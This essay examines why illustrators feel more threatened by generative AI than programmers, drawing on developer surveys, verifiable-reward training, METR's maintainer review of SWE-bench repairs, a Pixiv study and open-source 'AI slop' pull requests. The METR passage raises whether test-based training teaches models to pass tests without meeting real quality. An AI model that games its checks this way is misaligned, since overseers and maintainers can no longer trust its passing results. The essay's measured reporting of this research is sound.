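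It also explains the apparent leap in trust from 31 per cent in 2025 to 87 per cent in 2026. Stack Overflow reached 87 per cent by adding up the four replies that express at least some trust. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) shows that the earlier question covered only the accuracy of the output, with answers on a scale from high trust to distrust. Someone who doubted the accuracy of AI and therefore checked every line would have reported distrust in 2025 but counted as trusting in 2026, without having changed their opinion or habits.

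The closest comparison is between people at the top of each scale. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) reports that in 2025, 46 per cent distrusted AI and 33 per cent trusted it, with only 3 per cent trusting it highly. A year later, 6.6 per cent trusted it even for important decisions. Trust may well have risen, given how much the tools improved, but it can't have nearly tripled. The share of programmers with a favourable view of AI tools rose only from 60 to 62 per cent over the same period.

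Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported an earlier fall in trust, from 40 to 29 per cent, the latter being one of three slightly different figures the company has published for 2025. When it later compared the two surveys, Stack Overflow explained that it had added a neutral option in 2025, which redistributed the answers. A new neutral option can reduce the share who report trust without anyone trusting AI less. But it should also reduce the share who report distrust, and that share rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Programmers probably did become more suspicious in 2025, the year coding agents became everyday products.

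Their complaints that year suggest why. Waters reports that 66 per cent had received answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and that 45 per cent found debugging generated code more time-consuming. Code that compiles, looks plausible and is wrong in one case out of fifty can waste an afternoon because it has already passed the quick checks, whereas code that fails to compile wastes a few seconds.

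Programmers' uses of AI are better evidence than their stated trust in it. According to Stack Overflow, 67 per cent of those developing with AI in 2026 used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and 61 per cent used it for debugging. Only 20 per cent used it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers were already using. Programmers seem to prefer AI where they know enough to check its output quickly and can catch a fault before it does damage.

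*What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from the programming consultancy Ardan Labs, describes a similar pattern in the same survey. About 75 per cent of respondents found AI useful for writing code and 73 per cent for debugging and tidying it, but only 35 per cent for communication. Ardan Labs suggests this is because programmers can compile and test code, whereas communication depends on preference and on knowing the organisation. That may be right, but anyone can check a generated email by reading it, which takes less time than running most test suites. The 46 per cent who neither use AI for communication nor plan to may want to write to their colleagues themselves, which would give them something in common with the illustrators.

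### Checkable work is easier to automate

Checkable work is also the easiest to train a machine to do. On this view, programmers should be more worried than artists, because the tests that let them use AI comfortably also let AI developers improve it quickly.

The method is training with verifiable rewards, which improves a model by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. For code, it works roughly like this:

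1. Developers collect tasks that have an automatic check, such as a faulty program together with tests that the repaired program must pass.
2. The model attempts each task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A computer runs the tests on every attempt and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software adjusts the numbers in the network so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely and those made in failed attempts become less likely.
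5. The adjusted model attempts the next set of tasks, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple version of step 4, the strength of each adjustment is r − r̄, where r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts at that task. If two of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each success gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

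The original Codex learned by imitating programs that people had written. A model trained with verifiable rewards doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, and it can find methods that appear in none of its examples. Willison (2025) quoted a review of the year by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called this training the major new stage added to language models in 2025. Models trained on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach failed, which looks like reasoning to a human reader.

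Wei states the general idea as "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is suitable if it meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse, as well as pass or fail them.

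Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Google's system AlphaEvolve made progress on this problem by guessing and checking at large scale.

Our bill-splitting function meets most of these conditions. It falls short mainly on the last, which Wei says developers can work around by averaging passes and failures over many examples. The book cover is quick to check, but the art director and the author disagree about it, so it fails the first condition and therefore also the fourth.

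Karpathy drew a similar conclusion from economic history in *Verifiability* (2025). In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best predictor now is whether a machine can practise the work, which means it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. He writes that "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify", where Software 2.0 means neural networks trained towards an objective. He lists code and mathematics among the fields where AI progresses rapidly, and creative work among those where it lags.

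If Wei and Karpathy are right, programmers seem too relaxed about AI. In 2025, 64 per cent of Stack Overflow's respondents did not see it as a threat to their jobs, down slightly from 68 per cent a year earlier. But verifier's law concerns how easily developers can train a model to do a task, and a profession's prospects also depend on how good the model has to be. Image generators learned almost entirely by imitation, which Karpathy treats as one of the weaker methods, and by 2022 they were good enough to alarm illustrators. Coding agents became everyday products three years later. Artists faced competition from AI first, even though their work is harder to verify, because imitation was enough to produce pictures that many people would accept.

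Creative work may not stay behind, either. Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even models trained heavily with verifiable rewards still use a lot of human feedback. In that older method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers can do the same with pictures. Karpathy's list of verifiable things also includes the time people spend watching videos. By that standard a song is verifiable too, since a streaming service can measure when listeners skip it. A song that few people skip isn't necessarily good, but it might be good enough for a company that sells background music.

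Recent evidence also casts doubt on a sharp division between tasks that a machine can check and tasks that it can't, because whether a task counts as verifiable depends partly on how good the models already are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares 12 models, released over three years, on one hard-to-verify task, reproducing a piece of research. Finer measurement showed steady progress starting years before the later models succeeded, though their success had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, the same difficulty as with the eight failed attempts that gave a push of zero.

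### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

Both arguments depend on machines being able to check code, which they can do only partly. Tests sample a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A well-chosen sample is often enough to find ordinary faults. It is much less reliable for security, because an attacker will search for an input that nobody thought to test. Passing tests is also weak evidence that the design is sensible or that a colleague will be able to change the code next year.

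Researchers have measured part of this gap by showing generated code to the people who would have to maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early attempt. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's work passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, give or take 19 points. METR then checked the work by hand for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, untidy formatting and other weaknesses. Often the central logic was correct but the code still needed more work before it could be used. However, 18 tasks is a very small sample, and METR's own staff judged the code.

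METR followed with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real faults from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model receives the program and a description of the fault, and an automatic grader runs two sets of tests on the repair it writes. Tests that failed before the repair must now pass, which shows that the fault has gone, and tests that passed before must still pass, which shows that the repair has broken nothing they cover.

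METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 repairs that five AI models had written for three of these projects. The oldest model was from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and METR did not tell them which were which.

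The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human repairs. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as full marks, so that a model whose repairs they accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50. Even on this generous scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the generated repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported fault, even though they had passed every test.

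The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the reviewers' comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But METR also made the comparison more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

METR also found that the models' scores from the maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than their scores from the grader, though this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Training on tests could produce such a difference if it mainly taught models to pass tests. But among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

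Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. For 27 of the faults, maintainers looked at repairs that the grader had rejected, and they found a valid one in only one case.

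In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published FrontierCode, a newer and harder benchmark that uses maintainers' judgement from the start. More than 20 maintainers of 36 projects helped with it. The company Hyrax (2026) reported that the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing explicit criteria for what they would accept. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest subset. That figure is a poor estimate of how often today's agents produce acceptable code, because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty and developers have since released stronger models. It does confirm that in mid-2026 code could pass tests and still not satisfy a maintainer.

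The 40 hours also matter for Wei's argument because they are an example of lengthy preparation that makes later checking quick. Once a maintainer's taste is written down as a list of criteria, a developer can train a model against it, so training may soon cover the parts of software engineering that tests can't. An art director could presumably write such a list for book covers, though other art directors would be less likely to agree with it.

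The 68 per cent figure suggests that good code is partly a matter of taste. Experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the human repairs, all of which their own projects had once accepted. On average, they rated these repairs 90 per cent of the way to an acceptable change. So reviewers largely agree on whether code works and disagree about how polished it is, while opinions about a picture can differ from the start.

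### Pictures that look fine to the buyer

A quick check of a picture may be unreliable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Generative AI Angers Artists but Not Writers*, a newsletter essay from early 2023, argues that most people will accept a picture with faults that an artist would notice at once. According to the essay, artists fear that their customers won't see the difference between a machine's work and their own. They are not especially afraid that a machine can match them, and often mock its work.

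Its main example is the illustrator Hollie Mengert, whose drawings a Reddit user trained a version of Stable Diffusion to imitate. Mengert said of the generated characters, "I didn't see myself in it". She thought the model had picked up her brush textures and some colours and shapes, but the images didn't reflect the decisions she would have made, which are what get an illustrator hired. Few other people could have judged that, just as few people besides Tim Bray could have corrected his biography.

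The essay also claims that people are stricter with text than with pictures. Anyone can see that a misspelt word is wrong, and a false statement can discredit a whole article, whereas a viewer may never notice a slightly odd shadow. Small errors matter even more in code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running. This would explain why image generators could produce finished pictures while coding tools still suggested single lines and functions, which a programmer had to check and assemble.

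The idea is plausible, but the essay contains no measurements. A proper test would be to show the same pictures to illustrators and buyers and count the faults each group found. The argument also depends on the pictures having faults. Image generators have improved a lot since 2023, and the fewer mistakes they make, the harder it is for an illustrator to persuade a client that the generated version is worse. Some of what artists call faults may also be irrelevant to the buyer's purpose. A café owner who wants a cheerful picture for a menu and gets one has not clearly checked it badly, even if an illustrator would find faults in it.

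The more important difference between the professions may be who has the authority to reject faulty work. People can be much more relaxed about a machine's mistakes when they have that authority. In a software project, the people who can see the faults usually also decide whether the code goes in. METR's maintainers could turn down half of the passing repairs because that is their job. A freelance illustrator may see everything that is wrong with a generated cover, but the publisher decides whether to print it.

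This difference would shrink if people without programming training began to approve software themselves. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, nearly 77 per cent of programmers said that vibe coding was not part of their professional work, but other people can now vibe-code too. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether a stranger could read everyone's private messages. The owner of a vibe-coded booking site is in much the same position as the café owner with the menu, except that an unnoticed fault in the menu will probably never do any harm.

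## What a mistake costs, and who pays for it

In November 2022 Appenzeller and colleagues forecast that AI would replace artists long before programmers, and gave the consequences of mistakes as a main reason. A program has to be correct, so somebody must verify generated code, and they thought this took nearly as much effort as writing it. They cited a study that found security weaknesses in 40 per cent of the code generated in high-risk programming situations. They estimated that Copilot at most doubled a programmer's output, and that earlier improvements in programming languages had done as much.

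A picture seldom has to be correct in that sense. Guido Appenzeller retrained an image model on a few dozen photographs of himself for about 50 cents, and could then generate portraits for a tenth of a cent each. An artist who made a similar picture in an hour for ten dollars would cost ten thousand times as much as the computing. The essay also allows up to a minute for typing a prompt and choosing among a dozen results. At ten dollars an hour, that minute costs about 17 cents, so the artist would cost about sixty times as much. Real commissions often cost hundreds of dollars, so the saving is still very large.

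Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and it told founders in the essay that generative AI was "strictly a positive tool" for them, which is a reason to be wary of its enthusiasm about pictures. But the firm had just as much reason to exaggerate what coding tools could do, so its investments don't explain the essay's caution about code.

The forecast was too cautious about coding tools. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI generated 56 per cent of their code on average, up from about 28 per cent in 2025. In Stack Overflow's short survey of April 2026, which traeai reposted, 59 per cent of respondents used AI agents at work at least occasionally, although the share who used no AI-assisted technology at all also rose in a year, from 14 to 21 per cent. Coding agents now run the tests and correct many of their own failures,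 whereas the forecast assumed that checking code would remain almost as laborious as writing it. The gap it described as "long before" was less than three years, counting from the public image generators of 2022 to everyday coding agents. The essay was right that generated pictures would be good enough for many buyers first. Its claim that software would still need capable programmers has held up better than its estimate of how much they would gain from the tools.

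### A cheap tool can be the expensive choice

The reasoning behind the forecast fits into a short formula. The expected cost of using a generator is

g + c + q × L

where g is the cost of generating the output, c is the cost of checking it, q is the chance that a fault gets past the check, and L is the loss the fault then causes. A professional charges a fee in place of g. Professionals make mistakes too, so their work also needs checking and carries its own q × L. All the figures below are invented.

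| Job | Who does it | Generation or fee | Checking | Chance of an undetected fault | Loss from a fault | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog illustration | Image generator | £1 | £5 | 20% | £20 | £10 |
| Blog illustration | Illustrator | £200 | £5 | 5% | £20 | £206 |
| Payments program | Coding tool | £50 | £2,000 | 10% | £200,000 | £22,050 |
| Payments program | Engineer | £10,000 | £2,000 | 1% | £200,000 | £14,000 |

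Even a bad generator saves the blogger money, because the expected cost would be only £26 if every picture had a fault that the blogger missed. The company that needs a payments program should hire the engineer, even though the tool's output costs almost nothing, because a one-in-ten chance of losing £200,000 is an expected loss of £20,000.

This second result could easily change, because the coding tool becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of an undetected fault falls below about 6 per cent. Either better tests or a better model could bring it that low. Suppose 40 per cent of the generated programs are faulty and the tests miss a quarter of those, which gives the 10 per cent in the table. Tests that missed only one faulty program in twenty would reduce the figure to 2 per cent, and the total would be £9,050 even if they added £3,000 to the cost of checking. With the old tests, a model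 that produced faulty programs only 8 per cent of the time would also bring the figure to 2 per cent, for a total of £6,050. Better tests would reduce the cost of the engineer's work too, but by much less, because expected faults account for only £2,000 of it.

In the formula, the £5 for checking a blog picture is the blogger's own time, whereas the £2,000 for checking a payments program goes to an engineer. Because mistakes in such programs are expensive, programmers keep a part in work that a machine has started, and so have a reason to see the tool as theirs. But that part can shrink. In the example with the better model, the company spends £2,000 on engineers' time, instead of the £12,000 it would have spent on having one engineer write the program and another check it.

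In practice, q is the hardest number to find. A company knows what it paid for the tool and roughly what an outage would cost, but it learns how many faults got past its tests only after they cause trouble. A cautious employer will therefore keep engineers on critical work for some time after the tool has become good enough to do that work without them.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

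Mistakes matter more in some kinds of art than in others. A character's shirt can have any number of buttons in a single illustration, but it needs the same number in every panel of a comic. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference to measure how an image generator affected artists on Pixiv, the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation.

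NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, at prices from ten dollars a month. It used Stable Diffusion, which partly relies on chance, so two pictures from the same prompt could show the same character with different clothes and a different guitar. By November, AI had generated about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists, those who had posted before the launch, went on to post mainly generated work. Most of the generated pictures came from newcomers. New illustrators who relied on AI uploaded an average of 15 posts a month, about ten times as many as established illustrators.

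Kim and colleagues collected all of the nearly 10.5 million posts made on Pixiv between April 2021 and March 2023. Pixiv requires artists to declare generated work when they upload it, and runs its own detection software to catch those who don't. The researchers classified artists by what they had mostly posted before the launch, and counted 674,668 established illustrators and 59,887 established comic artists.

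They then compared how each group's behaviour changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If a holiday or a change to the website leads everyone to post less, both groups decline and the effect cancels out. What remains is the extra change among illustrators, who faced far more competition from AI. In the researchers' model, the logarithm of the number of posts expected from artist i in month t is

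β × Illustratorᵢ × Afterₜ + μᵢ + λ

where Illustratorᵢ is 1 for illustrators and 0 for comic artists, Afterₜ is 1 from October 2022 onwards, and μᵢ allows for the artist's usual rate of posting. The last term, λ, allows for monthly changes in the popularity of the franchise the artist mostly draws, such as Pokémon. The estimate of β was −0.107, and since e^(−0.107) is about 0.90, illustrators posted 10.1 per cent less than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Before the launch the two groups had moved together.

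The decline in posts was larger among illustrators who usually linked their posts to a shop or a paid subscription (14.3 per cent) than among the others (9.4 per cent). The most prolific 1 per cent cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the least active half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details.

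Viewers' attention fell more than uploads did. New bookmarks per illustration, which users add to save a picture, fell by 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics. The drop was largest in the franchises that attracted the most generated pictures. Uploads also tended to fall more in those franchises, but the pattern was weak enough that chance could explain it. Illustrators whose subjects were most exposed to AI began to avoid tags common on generated pictures and spread their work over more franchises.

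These results fit the argument about mistakes well. People used the generator for illustrations, where inconsistent details did no harm, and illustrators lost part of their audience. The exact size of the loss is less certain. If some viewers moved from illustrations to comics, the comparison group, the loss would look bigger than it was. Comic artists also faced a little competition from AI, which would make the loss look smaller. Some illustrators may also have stopped posting in protest or moved to another site. The study covers only six months after the launch and has no income figures, so it can't show how much paid work illustrators lost. The comic artists' advantage came from a weakness in one 2022 generator, and a model that draws the same shirt in every panel would remove that advantage.

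### Engineers take more care where more is at stake

Programmers also seem to use AI more freely where a mistake does little harm. The clearest figures come from a survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, summarised in ADMIN Magazine's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI’s Effectiveness*. Of the developers surveyed, 88 per cent used AI for prototypes and 83 per cent for internal software their company could manage without. The figure was 73 per cent for applications that customers used, and even for critical services it was 58 per cent.

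Stack Overflow's contrast between writing familiar code, at 67 per cent, and working on production systems, at 20 per cent, looks much sharper than Sonar's, but the two surveys asked about different things. If an engineer has an agent write part of a payments system, reviews every line and then deploys it by hand, Sonar would count that as critical use, but Stack Overflow would not count it as production use. Many programmers also never operate live systems, so some of the other 80 per cent may have no occasion to use AI there. Stack Overflow concluded that AI "gets shown the door" once code reaches the production server, but a survey of people who run such servers would be better evidence.

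About three times as many programmers said they would trust AI if its work was easy to check as said they would trust it if the risk was low. Stack Overflow (2026) summarised the most popular reply as trust in tasks that were both low-risk and easy to verify, but the reply mentioned only verification. A sensible programmer would consider both, since careful checking matters most when a fault would be serious.

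Even inside a company, the person who generates code may not be the one who deals with its faults. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Some of the time that developers save may therefore be time that their managers lose, though leaders may just be quicker to notice or report the time they spend on corrections.

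### Volunteers who check other people's generated code

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, and many depend on volunteers to review pull requests from strangers. The contributor only has to generate the code, while the maintainers have to check it and deal with any faults they miss. Contributors can therefore benefit from sending code that does the project more harm than good.

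GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* notes that creating a pull request has never been easier, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long as before. Developers merged, or accepted, about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026. Contributors can gain from submitting pull requests even if the project doesn't. Neil (2026), a maintainer, argues in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that recruiters look at candidates' GitHub profiles, so a job-seeker can ask an AI model to find well-known projects, find faults in them and propose fixes, without using the software. Neil accepts that some of these contributors are sincere and calls the suspicion about the rest cynical.

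Maintainers call low-quality generated contributions "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as slop. After removing false matches by hand, they found 1,786 such pull requests from 1,074 contributors. Maintainers had marked almost none before mid-2025. The monthly number reached 50 in October 2025 and 342 in May 2026, then stayed near that level in June and July.

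Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 contributions. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours, which suggests that maintainers have learned to recognise slop quickly, or that they have stopped explaining themselves. Only 14 per cent of contributors disclosed at the start that they had used AI. Maintainers often gave no reason for a rejection. When they did, they complained in 122 cases that the changes made no sense, and in 117 they said little more than that the code looked AI-generated. They mentioned only 42 times that the program would not build. An automatic check can catch that problem, so most of the burden was work that only a person could do.

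The researchers found labelled slop in just 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two of those accounted for 42 per cent of the cases. Slop may be a serious nuisance for a few famous projects but rare elsewhere. However, the researchers could find only pull requests that maintainers had labelled, and many people close a bad one without labelling it, so Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a minimum.

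Godot, a free program for making video games, is one project whose rules have tightened. On 16 February 2026 its maintainer Rémi Verschelde complained of having to second-guess every pull request from a newcomer, several times a day. According to Spilled's *Godot Engine maintainers say AI-code submissions crush their ability to keep up*, he had to ask whether a person had written any of the code, whether the contributor understood it, and whether the test results were made up. Godot still allowed limited help from AI then. On 24 June, Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reported that pull requests with disclosed AI use made up only 1.27 per cent of those merged in recent releases. The burden on maintainers could still be heavy, because rejected contributions also take time to review.

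Six days later, Godot (2026) announced stricter rules that banned autonomous agents and vibe coding, and required anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation. Outlook Respawn (2026) noted that a shortage of qualified reviewers had created a backlog before generated code made it worse. The project was also losing the chance to train future colleagues by correcting beginners' code. According to PC Gamer, the Godot Foundation complained of feedback "being absorbed by a machine".

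LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, chose a milder rule. *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (Kleckner, 2026), a draft under discussion on 13 January 2026, let contributors use any tool they liked, provided they read and reviewed all generated code and text before asking anyone else to. LLVM calls unreviewed output an "extractive contribution", because it extracts work from the maintainers. Its policy also forbids using AI to fix the easy faults that the project sets aside for beginners, which are seldom urgent and serve mainly to teach newcomers the code.

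Rules of this kind depend on honesty. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws, for which the project paid rewards. LWN reported that he added a form requiring people to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned reporters could return the next day with a new account, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026 curl ended the rewards.

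On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub 2026). The limit works without detecting AI. Someone with ten generated fixes and a limit of two has to decide which are worth a maintainer's time, so the contributor does some of the checking. Pixiv had a comparable problem with generated pictures, and in May 2023 it restricted large-scale uploads. On both sites, people could produce new work far faster than anyone could look at it.

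Programmers who dislike this flood don't necessarily dislike the tools. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, calls coding agents amazing for learning, but describes contributors who sent more than ten pull requests in a day and answered review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI text. Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, can improve generated code without a stranger relaying messages to and from a model. Some projects make the same distinction in their bans. Open Source Says No, a catalogue that listed 22 projects with bans on 11 November 2026, quotes the search engine Meilisearch as refusing generated content in "external contributions". Other projects go further. The makers of the networking library OkHttp say they don't use generative tools in their own code or documentation either.

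### Accurate drawings and throwaway programs

If artists felt threatened mainly because mistakes in their work have minor consequences, artists whose mistakes have serious consequences should be calmer. A medical illustrator who puts an artery in the wrong place can mislead a surgeon, and a drawing of a beetle is useless for identification if the legs have the wrong number of joints. Such a picture has a large L in the formula, and only an expert can check it, so it resembles the payments program more than the blog illustration. By this reasoning, publishers should keep hiring people who know anatomy, and those people could use an image generator much as engineers use a coding agent, keeping what is right and fixing the rest.

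There is little sign that expensive mistakes have reconciled artists to AI in this way. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 99 per cent of artists disliked generative AI, so any specialism is unlikely to be content with it unless the survey reached very few of its artists. On Pixiv, comic artists faced less competition than illustrators but were even less likely to adopt the generator (0.27 against 0.49 per cent), perhaps because it drew comics badly. A coding agent can help an engineer with critical software because the engineer can correct a single faulty function, but a comic artist who got a different guitar in every panel would have saved little or no work compared with drawing the page by hand.

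Sonar's respondents used AI most for prototypes, which are rough programs that show whether an idea works. Their makers often throw them away, so a fault does about as little harm as one in a blog picture. Programmers might be expected to resent AI most here, because this is the work for which a buyer could most easily do without an engineer. But a salaried engineer loses no fee when a prototype takes an afternoon instead of a fortnight. A freelancer who builds simple websites for local shops is closer to the illustrator's position, since a shopkeeper can put up with a clumsy page as easily as with a clumsy picture.

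## The skill needed to get a usable result

A shopkeeper may be willing to accept a clumsy web page, but they first have to be able to get one without an engineer. That depends on the skill barrier, the expertise a person needs to get a usable result from a tool and to recognise it as usable. Getting past the barrier takes four abilities: specifying the result, steering the tool towards it, recognising a good result, and repairing a bad one.

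Suppose someone who teaches pottery wants a poster for a beginners' class, and a website where people can book and pay for places.

| Ability | The poster | The booking website |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Ask for a cheerful poster with the date and price. The generator chooses everything else, and many different choices would do. | Decide what happens when two people book the last place at once, or when someone cancels after paying. If the teacher doesn't think of these cases, the tool has to guess. |
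| Steering | Ask for warmer colours or larger lettering, or just ask again. | Describe a fault well enough for the tool to find its cause. "It doesn't work on my phone" may not be enough. |
| Recognising | Look at it, though a designer might notice that nobody could read the date from across the street. | Make a test booking, which won't reveal that a stranger can download the customer list. |
| Repairing | Seldom necessary, because the teacher can throw the poster away and generate another. | Fix the fault without losing the bookings that customers have already made. |

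The poster is easier than the website at every step, but being able to recognise a good result matters most, because a user who can do so can keep generating new versions instead of repairing a bad one. Suppose one generated poster in five is good enough. A batch of ten then has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of containing at least one good poster, and the teacher can pick it out by eye. If one website in five is secure and the teacher can't tell which, generating ten and choosing one gives only a 20 per cent chance of a secure site. An engineer who could tell them apart would have an 89 per cent chance.

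This may explain the two professions' different attitudes. If clients have all four abilities, they can use the tool instead of hiring a professional. If only a professional has them, clients still need to hire one, and the tool makes that person more productive. This explains the difference only if an artist's training adds little to what anyone can get from an image generator, and an engineer's training adds a lot to what anyone can get from a coding agent. Researchers have tested both claims and found neither entirely right.

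### Losing the hard part of a job or the easy part

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) treat every job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need scarce training. They argue that if a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and wages rise. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and wages fall.

Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk whose work was largely routine forty years ago. Accounting software took over the filing and basic arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the difficult problems. Their wages rose 39 per cent while their numbers fell 32 per cent. Inventory clerks had needed training for tracking and pricing, but scanners and stock systems took over those tasks and left the clerks with counting and shelf-stocking. Their wages fell 13 per cent and their numbers grew 175 per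 cent.

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. It estimated how much expertise a task needed from how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, wages rose by 18 per cent. This effect is separate from the effect of gaining or losing tasks, so a job that loses many tasks can still shrink because employers need less of it.

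A task can be easy in one job and the hardest part of another. Autor and Thompson apply this to software engineers. When AI takes over boilerplate code and routine debugging, senior engineers can spend more time on design, but writing working code was the main thing junior engineers had to offer. Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' wages to rise and entry-level wages to fall, and there may be more jobs for people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. These are predictions, since their data end before generative AI.

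They don't discuss illustrators, but their reasoning extends easily to them. Illustrators spent years learning to draw and paint, and an image generator takes over exactly that work. The remaining work is mostly agreeing on a brief and choosing among versions, and the client already did half of that. An art director who always paid others to draw is closer to the senior engineer. This may be one reason broad surveys of "creatives" find so much less hostility than Jiang and colleagues found among working artists.

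Illustrators are worse off than inventory clerks in one respect, because a warehouse still had to employ someone to count the stock, while a client can make their own poster without hiring anyone. Autor and Thompson would predict growth in the number of people doing the work, but most of them may be clients and hobbyists, such as the newcomers who filled Pixiv with generated pictures.

### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

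*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus et al., 2025) tested whether artistic training helps people use an image generator. The study recruited 50 professional visual artists, averaging 22 years' experience, and 49 laypeople with similar education and the same mix of native and non-native English speakers.

Each participant saw eight reference pictures. They tried to copy four of them as closely as possible. For the other four, they tried to generate a picture as different as possible in content and appearance, using a prompt that had to begin with the words describing the original's subject. A participant whose prompt had to start with a grey Mini Cooper, for instance, had to hide or transform the car. Participants had two minutes to write up to 30 words. A fast version of Stable Diffusion then produced four pictures, and participants had 30 seconds to choose the best.

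A computer model scored the results by converting each picture into a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the score is their cosine similarity,

a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. A high score was good for copies and a low score was good for the creative task.

Artists did better at both tasks, but not by much. Their copies scored 0.03 higher than the laypeople's, on a scale where a typical artist's copy scored about 0.90. In the creative task, their pictures were 0.02 further from the original. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but being an artist accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in copying scores and 1 per cent in creative scores. It is hard to say what 0.03 would mean to a client, because no person judged the pictures.

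In the study, naming an artistic style and describing the setting both made prompts more successful, and longer prompts did slightly better. Describing the subject in detail was risky because a wrong colour or adjective could make the whole picture less like the target. Artists named a style more often than laypeople did, but otherwise the two groups wrote surprisingly similar prompts.

Artists were no better at choosing the best of the four pictures, but that may be because the four were usually almost alike. Participants also couldn't revise a prompt after seeing the result, or edit the picture. The experiment therefore tested specification thoroughly, but it barely tested recognition and didn't test steering or repair. It could not have detected, for example, the advantage of an illustrator who can paint over a badly drawn hand.

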